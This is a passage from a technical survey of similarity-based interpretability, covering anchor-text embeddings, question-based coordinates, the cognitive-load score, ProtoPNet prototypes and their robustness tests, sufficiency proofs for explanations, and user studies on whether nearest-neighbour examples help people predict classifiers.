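Anchors lowered the scores of AnglE, the best of the three, by about 3 points on similarity and nearly 10 on retrieval. The anchor version still beat OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an older commercial encoder, on similarity (82.31), but not on retrieval (58.03). BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method, scored 43.23 on retrieval. In a third test, which grouped texts by topic, anchors lowered AnglE's score by about 3 points and ModernBERT's by 8, while Sentence-BERT's improved slightly.

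AnglE's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so representing them by their dot products with 500 anchors inevitably loses information. At least 524 independent directions have no effect on any of the dot products. Two documents that differ mainly along those directions get nearly the same coordinates, which probably matters more for finding one document among thousands than for judging whether two sentences are roughly alike.

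Another reason to expect changes, even with more anchors, is that comparing two lists of similarities isn't the same as comparing two embeddings. Wang and colleagues give an example with two paper titles, one on recognising names in text and one on a patch antenna. The anchors are four other titles, shortened here to their subjects.

| Anchor text | Title on recognising names | Title on a patch antenna |
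|---|---|---|
| Recognising names and relations | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Emotions in tutoring dialogue | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Antenna for wireless services | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Antenna with dual tapered slots | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The pattern is easy to read because each title is most similar to the anchors on its own subject. But the cosine between the two columns is 0.85, which looks high for two papers with so little in common. All the similarities are positive, so the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. A high cosine isn't a problem in a test based on ranks, as long as related texts have even higher ones.

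A similarity of 0.36 between a paper on names and a paper on antennas presumably means that the two are unrelated, but a reader who expects unrelated texts to score zero would see a moderate resemblance. To interpret a single coordinate, a reader needs to know what values unrelated texts usually get, and the anchor text alone doesn't provide that.

### Coordinates that ask a question

Another kind of text embedding gives each coordinate a meaning in words. Each coordinate records a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text, such as whether it concerns sport, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. QAEmb-MBQA (2024) uses 10,654 questions, and CQG-MBQA (2025) uses 9,614. Wang and colleagues compare both with their own method.

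| Embedding | What a coordinate records | Coordinates | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | No assigned meaning | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 |
| LDIR with AnglE | Similarity to an anchor text | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 |
| CQG-MBQA | Answer to a question | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | Answer to a question | 10,654 | 65.20 | 17.19 |
| Bag of words | Count of a word | 28,996 | 56.22 | 23.95 |

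LDIR scores 5 points higher on similarity and 17 points higher on retrieval than the better question-based system, with about a twentieth as many coordinates. On these benchmarks, anchor texts are more efficient as coordinates than questions.

A question states how texts are alike, which is an advantage these scores don't measure. If two texts both have a 1 for "Is this about sport?", the language model has classified both as being about sport. The model may be wrong, but a reader can check its answer against the text. A reader has no comparable way to check a similarity of 0.69 to a paper on antennas.

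In their overview, Wang and colleagues rate the interpretability of LDIR as medium, below that of question-based embeddings and bags of words, which they rate as high. These ratings are the researchers' judgment, and they list human evaluation as future work.

### Cognitive load

They also report a numerical score for interpretability, which they take from the CQG-MBQA paper. It is called cognitive load, and for two binary embeddings $u$ and $v$ with $m$ coordinates it is

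$$\text{cognitive load} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i v_i.$$

A product is 1 only if both texts have a 1 in that position, so the load is the number of such positions. Suppose the first text is "The champions crossed the city on an open bus" and the second is "Football fans filled the city's streets".

| Question | First text | Second text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about sport? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention a vehicle? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
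| Does it mention a city? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention spectators? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it about politics? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it mention food? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it mention money? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The load is 2. A lower load is meant to be easier to interpret, because a person who wants to know why two texts count as similar has to read through the coordinates they share. ASIF's published arch trace has a load of 16, since 16 of its 23 pairs are nonzero for both the picture and the winning caption.

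Averaged over the similarity datasets, CQG-MBQA has a load of 449 and QAEmb-MBQA has a load of 1,467. To give LDIR a comparable score, Wang and colleagues set each text's 25 largest similarities to 1 and the rest to 0, which gave a load of 14 with 500 anchors. That load applies only to the binary version, which scores 75.87 on similarity, slightly below CQG-MBQA. The ordinary version scores 82.82.

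For the ordinary version with 500 anchors, the same formula gives a load of 47, but this is no longer a count. Halving every similarity would divide the load by four without changing any cosine. Wang and colleagues themselves note that the score doesn't apply to non-binary embeddings.

Even for binary embeddings, the load depends only on how much two lists overlap. Replacing all 500 displayed anchor texts with random strings of letters, without changing the numbers, would leave the load at 14, although nobody could then interpret the coordinates. Setting the 25 largest numbers in an ordinary AnglE embedding to 1 and the rest to 0 would limit its load to at most 25, far below the 449 of CQG-MBQA, but its coordinates would still have no assigned meaning.

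The load also depends on how the designer phrases the questions. If every question in the example were negated ("Is it not about sport?"), the 0s and 1s would swap. The two texts would then share three "yes" answers instead of two, so the load would rise by half even though the information stayed the same.

The load also depends on which texts are compared. Two identical texts share all 25 of their active anchors, so they have the highest possible load, even though their similarity is the easiest to explain. Two random selections of 25 anchors out of 500 would share 1.25 on average. The observed load of 14 suggests that many of the paired sentences in these tests resemble each other, or that some anchors are close to almost every text.

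A bag of words has a load of only 6, but also the lowest similarity score of all the systems compared. An embedding of all zeros would have a load of 0. Load is a reasonable measure of how much there is to read, and it is useful to know that a list has 14 entries rather than 1,467. But load doesn't measure whether a person would understand the 14 entries.

### Similarity in a stated respect

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the coordinates more specific. They replaced the general encoder with four models, each trained on one narrower task: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how close two sentences are in meaning, whether a review is positive, or whether a passage answers a question. Each model compared the input with 200 anchor texts, giving 800 coordinates in total. A reader could then see, for example, that a text resembled an anchor in sentiment but not in grammar.

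The new version is a direct response to Goodman's complaint, but it scored much lower than ordinary LDIR. On three of the similarity datasets, it averaged 61.39, compared with 81.38 for ordinary LDIR with 500 anchors and 74.44 for CQG-MBQA.

The 20-point loss probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by specifying the respect in which sentences are similar. The test measures overall similarity in meaning, but the new version has as many coordinates for grammar and sentiment as for meaning, and two sentences can share a sentiment and have nothing else in common. The four models were also different from AnglE, so some of the loss may come from weaker encoders. In a fairer test, people would rate sentences for similarity in one respect at a time.

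A further experiment tested LDIR with similarity measures that anyone can verify by hand. LDIR scored 17.99 on the full set of similarity tests when it counted the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and 22.34 when it measured the overlap between the two texts. It scored 82.82 with the cosine of two AnglE embeddings, so most of its accuracy depends on a measure that readers can't inspect.

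### Anchors that are no longer examples

Two methods from 2026 don't require anchors to be stored examples. One of them, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026), builds each anchor as a weighted average of many examples, with learned weights. It also replaces cosine similarity with a dot product between whitened embeddings, which keeps information about vector length.

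The test trains a classifier on the relative representations from one encoder and applies it, unchanged, to those from another. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100. On CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes, with 300 anchors, one pair of encoders scored 71.1 with random anchors and cosine similarity and 88.1 with the new method. When a classifier trained on English product reviews was applied to French ones, the score rose from 68.6 to 92.0. Even when the same encoder was used for training and testing on the images, learned anchors raised the score from 87.9 to 90.0, close to the 90.3 of the raw embeddings.

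The improvement came from combining learned anchors with the new similarity measure. When Svendsen and colleagues kept cosine similarity, learned and random anchors performed about equally well. The new measure brought its largest gains in accuracy with learned anchors, and with random ones it often did worse than cosine.

These coordinates can still be traced to examples, in a weak sense. With this kind of dot product, the similarity to an average of examples equals the average of the similarities. If an anchor were half the arch photograph and half the victory bus, and a picture had similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to them, the picture's coordinate would be 0.85. In practice, the method needs 5,000 to 10,000 examples to work well, and the formula gives every example a nonzero weight, so a full explanation of one coordinate would list thousands of examples. Svendsen and colleagues mention sparser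 mixtures, "for interpretability and speed", as future work.

ReLATE's anchors start as random vectors, 512 for images and 512 for text, and training adjusts them until pictures and their captions get similar coordinates. The anchors therefore don't correspond to actual photographs or captions. Kim and colleagues also compute similarities for each patch of a picture and each token of a caption, then give more weight to the parts that most resemble the anchor. This weighting raised the retrieval score from 48.3% to 59.2% with learned anchors, but lowered it with fixed ones. Even without the weighting, learned anchors did much better than all 82,783 fixed anchors used together, which scored 17.1%.

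Some of the learned anchors may be easier to interpret than a photograph. Kim and colleagues show one that responds to dogs in four different scenes, with the word "dog" getting the most weight in each caption, and another that responds to bicycles in the same way. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 512 anchors have such a clear subject.

A picture and its caption activated the same anchor most strongly in 45.5% of matching pairs from COCO and 27.9% from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, compared with about 1% of mismatched pairs. The anchors are therefore far from arbitrary. But this doesn't establish that a person could name what an anchor responds to, because a picture and its caption could both most strongly activate an anchor that mixes several unrelated things.

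Kim and colleagues list as a limitation that the anchors' roles emerge during training without anyone controlling them. To interpret an anchor in ReLATE, the user has to collect inputs that activate it and guess what they have in common, whereas an ASIF user can look up the photograph behind a coordinate before the system has processed any input.

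## Stress tests and proofs: whether the listed examples account for the decision

ReLATE's learned anchors no longer correspond to photographs. ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns its reference vectors, called prototypes, but ties each one to a patch of a training image. To explain a decision, it shows a few of these patches next to the parts of the new image they resemble. Much of the critical work on explaining decisions by similar examples concerns ProtoPNet and its successors.

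### How ProtoPNet uses prototypes

The encoder divides a picture into a grid, for example 7 by 7, and produces one vector per patch. If a patch's vector lies at distance $d$ from a prototype, their similarity is

$$\log \frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is 0.11 at a distance of 3 and 0.69 at a distance of 1, and it rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch, called the prototype's activation. A final layer multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

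The usual bird model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Training moves each prototype towards patches from pictures of its own species and away from patches of other species. Near the end, training replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from its species, so the patch a user sees is the one the network uses.

ASIF stores whole pictures with captions and does no training of its own. ProtoPNet stores parts of pictures, trains the encoder and the prototypes together, and learns how much each prototype counts for each species. Adding a species to ProtoPNet therefore takes more training as well as a few more photographs. But both systems depend on their similarity scores reflecting the resemblances people take them to reflect.

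### A head that matches a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if people and the network find the same patches similar. To test this, they trained three ProtoPNets with different encoders on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs.

Researchers took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and one of its most activated prototypes, such as a patch showing a head. They then searched for noise that would lower the prototype's similarity to the bird's head and raise its similarity to another part of the bird. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, but the network still named the right species.

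Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 photographs for each of two encoders. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five most activated prototypes to a different place, which is easier than moving a prototype chosen in advance. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues don't find this result very surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to specially designed noise. Designing the noise also requires full access to the network, so the experiment doesn't measure how often matches go wrong in ordinary use. The researchers are more worried about medical images, because anyone can see that a stomach isn't a head, but a user might not notice that the highlighted tissue is the wrong tissue.

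### Compression that people can't see

Their other experiment used JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all the training pictures of those species to 20% quality. A dataset that combined pictures from two sources could have a similar flaw by accident. At test time, they took compressed pictures that the network classified correctly, found the most activated prototype for each, and then fed in the uncompressed version. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but in the examples they show, the picture's similarity to that prototype fell sharply. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the network wasn't just giving lower scores to everything.

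The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the networks classified correctly. "Matching" means that Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the test pictures of the same 100 species. In the last two columns, they compressed randomly chosen training pictures, regardless of species.

| Encoder | Half the species compressed, matching test | Half the species compressed, original test | Random compression, matching test | Random compression, original test |
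|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Without the compression, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The pictures of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose pictures had been compressed, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species.

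Using compression is reasonable in one sense, because it did predict the species in the training data. But the explanation leaves it out, so a user who sees two patches with wings side by side assumes that the wings matched. The coordinate of 0.8 for the victory bus is ambiguous in the same way, except that here the user can't see one of the ways in which the patches are similar.

ASIF's stored pictures come from many websites, so they presumably differ in compression too. Its encoders weren't deliberately trained on a dataset in which compression revealed the answer, so the effect may be much smaller. A user could check by comparing a picture's nearest stored pairs before and after compressing it.

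### Sturdier training and more pictures per prototype

Random compression during training made the similarities much less erratic but didn't eliminate the problem. The loss in accuracy was small in this case, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe lower accuracy as a drawback of such remedies. On original pictures, the networks trained this way scored 76.3% to 77.7%, compared with 75.8% to 79.6% for ordinary ProtoPNets. Most of the loss came from no longer having the advantage of the artificial clue.

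Protection against designed noise lowers accuracy far more. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training pictures, reduced the success rate of the head-and-stomach attempts from 99.5% to 34.0% for one encoder and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. It also lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second. Hoffmann and colleagues say they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they describe their paper as a call for caution.

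Another response is to show more than one picture for each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns each prototype from a point into a ball, which can contain many training patches. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity to the prototype, so they all illustrate it equally accurately. In one example, ProtoPNet matches a male hummingbird's red throat to a single red-throated patch, and a user would conclude that the colour matters. The ball's patches include both grey and red throats, which suggests that the prototype covers the head and upper body more broadly.

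Accuracy hardly changed when balls replaced points as prototypes. With one encoder, ProtoPNet scored 80.1% with points and 80.7% with balls. The size of the balls needs tuning, because small ones often contain no training patch and large ones mix unrelated patches. In one model with 202 prototypes, slightly smaller balls left only 61 prototypes containing any training patches. When Ma and colleagues removed the empty ones, accuracy fell from about 85% to 81.5%.

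Showing several pictures makes it easier to guess what a prototype responds to, and Ma and colleagues also tested this with users. They acknowledge that the method still doesn't state the prototype's meaning in words. It also doesn't protect against noise, since nothing in the design prevents a picture of a stomach from landing inside a ball of head pictures.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations measured how far prototypes correspond to parts of a bird. *OPAL* (2026) reports two scores out of 100 on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird pictures in which people have marked the position of each body part. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same part across pictures of its species, and stability measures whether it still matches that part after random noise is added. ProtoPNet scored 28.3 for consistency and 56.7 for stability, while the paper's own method scored 50.5 and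 75.9. A stability of 56.7 is not reassuring, because random noise is a much milder test than noise designed to mislead the network.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes splitting a prototype that matched both birds' heads and their wings into one prototype for each. After ten such splits, the average purity of the affected prototypes, a measure of how reliably each matches a single part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. High accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show a bird classifier that reached 85% accuracy even though its prototypes were patches of car photographs.

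In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) counted the prototypes whose activation on a picture was above a tenth of the highest one. On bird pictures, ProtoPNet averaged 1,348 such prototypes out of 2,000. PIPNet, a later design that trains prototypes to respond alike to altered versions of the same patch, averaged 68. PIPNet was also the most stable when they changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the pictures and added noise, blur and mild compression. Their training differed from the original procedures, and their ProtoPNet was only 70.2% accurate, so a better-trained one might activate fewer prototypes.

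The stability of prototype activations depends heavily on the encoder. *ProtoQuant* (2026) notes that a slight change to a picture can activate a different set of prototypes, and proposes a prototype model that leaves a pretrained encoder unchanged. On a measure of how much a prototype's activation changes when the picture does, where lower is better, this model scored 0.07 with one encoder and 6.80 with another. ASIF also leaves its pretrained encoders unchanged, so its stability presumably depends just as much on which ones are used.

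The system in *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) is closer to ASIF. It stores 2,000 whole training images with their labels. In one test, Kim and Ha trained it to sort pictures into 20 broad groups, such as trees, without revealing the five narrower classes in each group, such as pines and oaks. The stored image with the highest activation belonged to the same narrow class as the new picture in 39.9% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the best earlier method and 2.3% for ProtoPNet.

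Kim and Ha give 1% as the chance level because there are 100 narrow classes. But a system that found the right group and then picked an image from it at random would score 20%, so their result is about twice what the broad labels alone would give. ProtoPNet's 2.3% means that its top prototype usually came from the wrong group. That low score may be due more to how poorly ProtoPNet worked in their tests than to the method itself, since it classified only 22% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 70% to 80% in other papers.

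### When a list guarantees the answer

Even if every similarity is stable and sensible, the user sees only a few of the examples, and the decision may depend on the rest. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, call for sufficient explanations, in which the stated facts about a picture guarantee the model's decision. If a different picture fits the same facts but gets a different decision, the explanation has left something out.

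They illustrate this with a classifier that has two classes, emperor penguins and royal penguins, and five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader, because a real network would show patches without names.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, original picture | Activation, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
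| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

For the original picture, the emperor score is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal score is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115. The network classifies it as a royal penguin, and a one-prototype explanation would list only the royal beak. In the altered picture, the royal beak is still the most activated prototype, again at 8, but the network classifies it as an emperor penguin, so the royal beak alone doesn't guarantee the decision.

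Two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction "royal" here. Suppose a user knows that the royal beak has an activation of 8, the emperor neck patch has 3, and every other prototype has at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak has an activation of 3, the back and belly have 3, and the crest has 0. The scores are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the prediction is still "royal". The neck patch is evidence against this prediction, but the explanation has to include it because its activation is the upper limit for every prototype listed after it. A list of only the examples that favour the winning class couldn't provide that limit.

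The general procedure likewise adds prototypes in order of activation. After each addition, it sets every unlisted activation to the value that most helps a rival class, either zero or the lowest listed activation. It stops when the original answer beats every rival. Soria and colleagues call the result an abductive latent explanation. In logic, "abductive" describes reasoning from a result to conditions that would produce it. "Latent" means that the conditions concern the network's internal vectors instead of pixels.

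### Limits on similarities that aren't listed

The worst case is often too pessimistic, because the prototypes have fixed positions and a patch can't be close to all of them at once. Soria and colleagues therefore also use the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. For a patch $z$ and prototypes $p_1$ and $p_2$, it gives

$$|d(z,p_1) - d(p_1,p_2)| \;\le\; d(z,p_2) \;\le\; d(z,p_1) + d(p_1,p_2).$$

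If the prototypes are 5 apart and the patch is 1 from $p_1$, its distance from $p_2$ must be between 4 and 6, so $p_2$ can't be very similar to that patch. If the patch is 4 from $p_1$, its distance from $p_2$ could be anything from 1 to 9, which rules out little. The method adds one patch-and-prototype pair at a time until these limits guarantee the answer, then removes any unnecessary pair.

ASIF uses cosines, and 1 minus the cosine doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Two vectors at right angles are 1 apart on that scale, but each is only 0.29 from the vector halfway between them. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, solve this by using the angle itself, which does obey it. If $s$ is the input's similarity to one anchor and $t$ is that anchor's similarity to another, the input's similarity to the other anchor lies between

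$$st - \sqrt{1-s^2}\sqrt{1-t^2} \quad\text{and}\quad st + \sqrt{1-s^2}\sqrt{1-t^2}.$$

In the earlier photograph example, the steel arch and the quarry face both have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor $a$, whose similarity to $b$ is 0.96. By the formula, any picture with a similarity of 0.8 to $a$ must have a similarity to $b$ between 0.6 and 0.936, and the steel arch and the quarry face are exactly at these two limits. The picture's similarity to the bare rock $c$, whose similarity to $a$ is only 0.6, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. So knowing a picture's similarity to a displayed example tells us a good deal about its similarity to stored examples that closely resemble the displayed one, and very little about its similarity to the others.

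### How long the lists have to be

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of activations a list needed to guarantee the model's answer. The last column uses the triangle inequality and counts pairs of one patch and one prototype.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Activations, all answers | Activations, correct answers | Activations, wrong answers | Pairs, all answers |
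|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 8.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 5,072 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 3,755 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 10,653 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 547 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 323 |

The average list needs more than ten activations on every dataset except MNIST, and about nine tenths of all the prototypes on CIFAR-100. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual short explanations from these models are misleading, or "optimistic".

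That conclusion is a little strong, because the procedure considers every combination of activations that it can't rule out, including some that no photograph would ever produce. The proof can therefore fail for the top ten activations even if no real picture has the same top ten and a different answer. This makes the lengths upper limits on what a user needs to know. But for a list of ten to be enough, a length of 240 or 900 would have to be at least 24 or 90 times too high.

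Pair counts for large pictures are much higher than activation counts because each activation summarises the comparison of one prototype with every patch. A bird picture has 49 patches, so its 239.3 activations summarise about 11,700 comparisons, slightly more than the 10,653 pairs. The fairest comparison is CIFAR-10, where each picture has only one patch. There, the triangle inequality shortens the average list from 41.4 to 8.7.

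The lists are longer for wrong answers than for correct ones. For birds and pets, the triangle method had to list every possible pair before it could guarantee a wrong answer, and for birds that is 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of the list could serve as a warning that a prediction is uncertain. They accept that nobody can make sense of thousands of facts about one picture, but consider this a finding about prototype networks, not a fault of their method.

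A designer can also train a model to rely on fewer examples. Kim and Ha's system uses a penalty to concentrate its activation on about three stored images, the number it shows to users. Removing the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.7% to 97.4%. But even when three images have most of the activation, they may not guarantee the answer.

### A top ten for ASIF

When ASIF compares captions for a picture, the length of the picture's vector is the same for every caption, so it can't affect the choice. Anyone who has the picture's $k$ similarities and the vectors of the candidate captions can therefore work out exactly which caption ASIF chooses. The complete list of similarities is a sufficient explanation by construction.

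With 800 similarities, though, a user is likely to see only the closest few. In the four-pair example, the closest pair alone doesn't guarantee the caption. A picture with a similarity of 0.9 to the arch could be just as similar to the victory bus, and if its third pair were the dog instead of the bridge, the caption "bus" would win. Adding the bus's actual similarity of 0.8 is enough, because the arch and the bus together put "triumphal arch" ahead, and the only other pair that counts, the bridge, favours the arch. As with the penguins, the explanation has to include the strongest evidence for the losing side.

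A list of the top ten pairs can fail to account for the decision even when all ten support the same caption. Suppose each has a similarity of 0.9 to the picture, which becomes 0.43 when raised to the eighth power. Caption A's vector is spread evenly over these ten pairs and caption B's over the other 790. After rescaling to length 1, A has a coordinate of 0.316 for each of its ten pairs, and B has a coordinate of 0.036 for each of its 790.

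| Similarity of each of the other 790 pairs | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.47 | A |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 1.62 | B |

The ten displayed pairs are the same in both cases. Real captions won't divide the pairs this neatly, and in the published arch trace most of the contributing pairs supported the winner. A short list may well be enough for a clear picture like that one, but this seems less likely for satellite images, where the nearest stored pairs were often irrelevant.

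Soria and colleagues point out that adding one activation at a time works with any similarity measure. The difference between two classes' scores must be a weighted sum of the activations, which is true of ASIF once we leave out the picture's length. A designer could therefore easily find how many pairs each picture needs and show the user that many, with a note that no other pair has a higher similarity than the last one shown.

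A sufficiency proof takes the similarities as given. In the head-and-stomach experiment, a list of activations could guarantee the predicted species even though one of them came from the wrong part of the bird. Noise tests and sufficiency proofs check different steps of the explanation, so passing one is no evidence of passing the other.

### Consistency and sufficiency as probabilities

A guarantee for every conceivable picture may be more than most users need. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask how often an explanation holds for the inputs that a model actually receives. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ and $e(x)$ its explanation. For another input $x'$ drawn at random, they define

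$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big),$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big).$$

Consistency here measures whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, whereas the consistency score in *OPAL* concerns body parts. Sufficiency also counts inputs that fit the explanation but received a different explanation.

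Suppose a system explains each answer by showing the nearest stored photograph. A photograph of an arch is the nearest one for ten pictures, and the system labels nine of them "arch" and one "bus". The consistency is 0.9 for each of the nine and 0.1 for the other, an average of 0.82. Measuring sufficiency requires deciding which pictures the explanation "it resembles this arch" applies to. If it applies only to pictures whose nearest photograph is the arch, the two measures are the same. If it applies to every picture whose similarity to the arch is above 0.8, it may also include pictures whose nearest photograph is of a bridge. If 20 pictures are above that threshold and 12 of them are labeled "arch", the sufficiency for each of those 12 is 0.6.

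Dasgupta and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold because people can check it more easily. To confirm that a photograph is the nearest one, a user would need access to the whole stored collection. The same problem applies to every coordinate that ASIF keeps.

These probabilities depend on the mix of inputs, so an explanation can be reliable in one setting and not in another. They are also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat, because the estimate comes from comparing inputs that share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so both measures were exactly 1. With 2,048 possible explanations, they needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9. They also prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect system from one that scores 0.5.

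ASIF's full explanations are of this kind, as two different pictures will almost never have the same 800 similarities. This matters only for shortened lists, because the arithmetic already shows that the full list determines the answer. Even if the system showed only the nearest pair, there would be up to 1.6 million possible explanations. By the paper's formula, keeping the mean squared error of the estimate below 0.1 could take about 650 million pictures, although far fewer would be enough if most pictures shared a small number of nearest pairs.

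One remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same, for instance by grouping all stored pairs that show triumphal arches. The estimated consistency then depends heavily on the grouping. Dasgupta and colleagues tried several groupings with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features and is perfectly consistent by design. On one dataset of personal records, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02 without grouping, 0.15 when they kept only the order of the features, and 0.95 when they rounded the numbers.

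## Studies with people: whether similar examples help a user understand a model

Even when a list of stored examples fully accounts for a model's decision, a person reading it may be unable to predict what the model will do with the next picture. To find out whether examples help, researchers have to give people a task, and the choice of task largely determines what the study can show.

In some studies, people say whether they find an explanation useful or convincing. In others, they judge whether two items look alike, predict the model's answer, or judge whether that answer is wrong. Someone can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, points out that a participant may recognise the bird but not foresee that the model will misclassify it. The paper therefore counts how often participants pick the same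 class as the model, whether or not that class is correct. Researchers call the ability to predict a model's answers simulatability.

### Predicting a classifier with and without neighbours

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether similar images help people predict how a model will label a photograph. They showed 149 people online 60 photographs, which a classifier had labeled as baseball or not baseball. Most of the photographs without baseball showed other sports. For each photograph, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, rated their confidence, and then learned the classifier's answer.

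The photographs came in three blocks of 20. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, while the control group continued without them. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| Block | Control group | Group with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First (nobody saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

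The difference of 1.5 in the last block is far too large to be chance. But Glasgow and colleagues chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 14 in every block, so anyone who recognised baseball and always predicted the correct label would have scored 14. The control group scored below 14 throughout, presumably because they expected errors in the wrong places. The group with neighbours scored 0.3 above 14, which could easily be chance. So the neighbours helped people do as well as this very simple rule, but there is little sign that they helped people do better.

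The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class that the classifier chose. When few of them did, people who saw them predicted worse than the control group. Participants seem to have treated the neighbours as votes for a label, which was a reasonable guess, but this classifier did not use neighbours. An encoder turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) produced the label from those numbers.

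Glasgow and colleagues reduced the embedding's 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, which draws a map where similar items mostly end up close together. They then took the four closest photographs on the map as neighbours. These may differ from the four closest in the full embedding. Neighbours from the full embedding might have helped more, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

Seeing neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs. The group that saw neighbours labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, before any were shown, but only 92.4% and then 93.4% with neighbours. The control group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of the control group. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the classifier did. The researchers had deliberately chosen photographs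 whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary pictures. It is still worrying for anyone who wants people to check a model's answers while looking at stored examples.

The participants' comments suggest that seeing neighbours changed what they thought about. Those who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about equipment and uniforms. They also made better predictions than the control group but were slightly less confident, averaging 4.75 on a seven-point scale against 4.89. Across both groups, some of the better predictors worked out that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves, while one poor predictor wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment.

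### Judging two items alike and predicting the model

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found that people can predict a similarity-based model well even when they disagree with its similarities. They tested ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, along with five of its successors and a separate method for finding visual concepts. The participants were paid online workers, and the pictures showed birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs.

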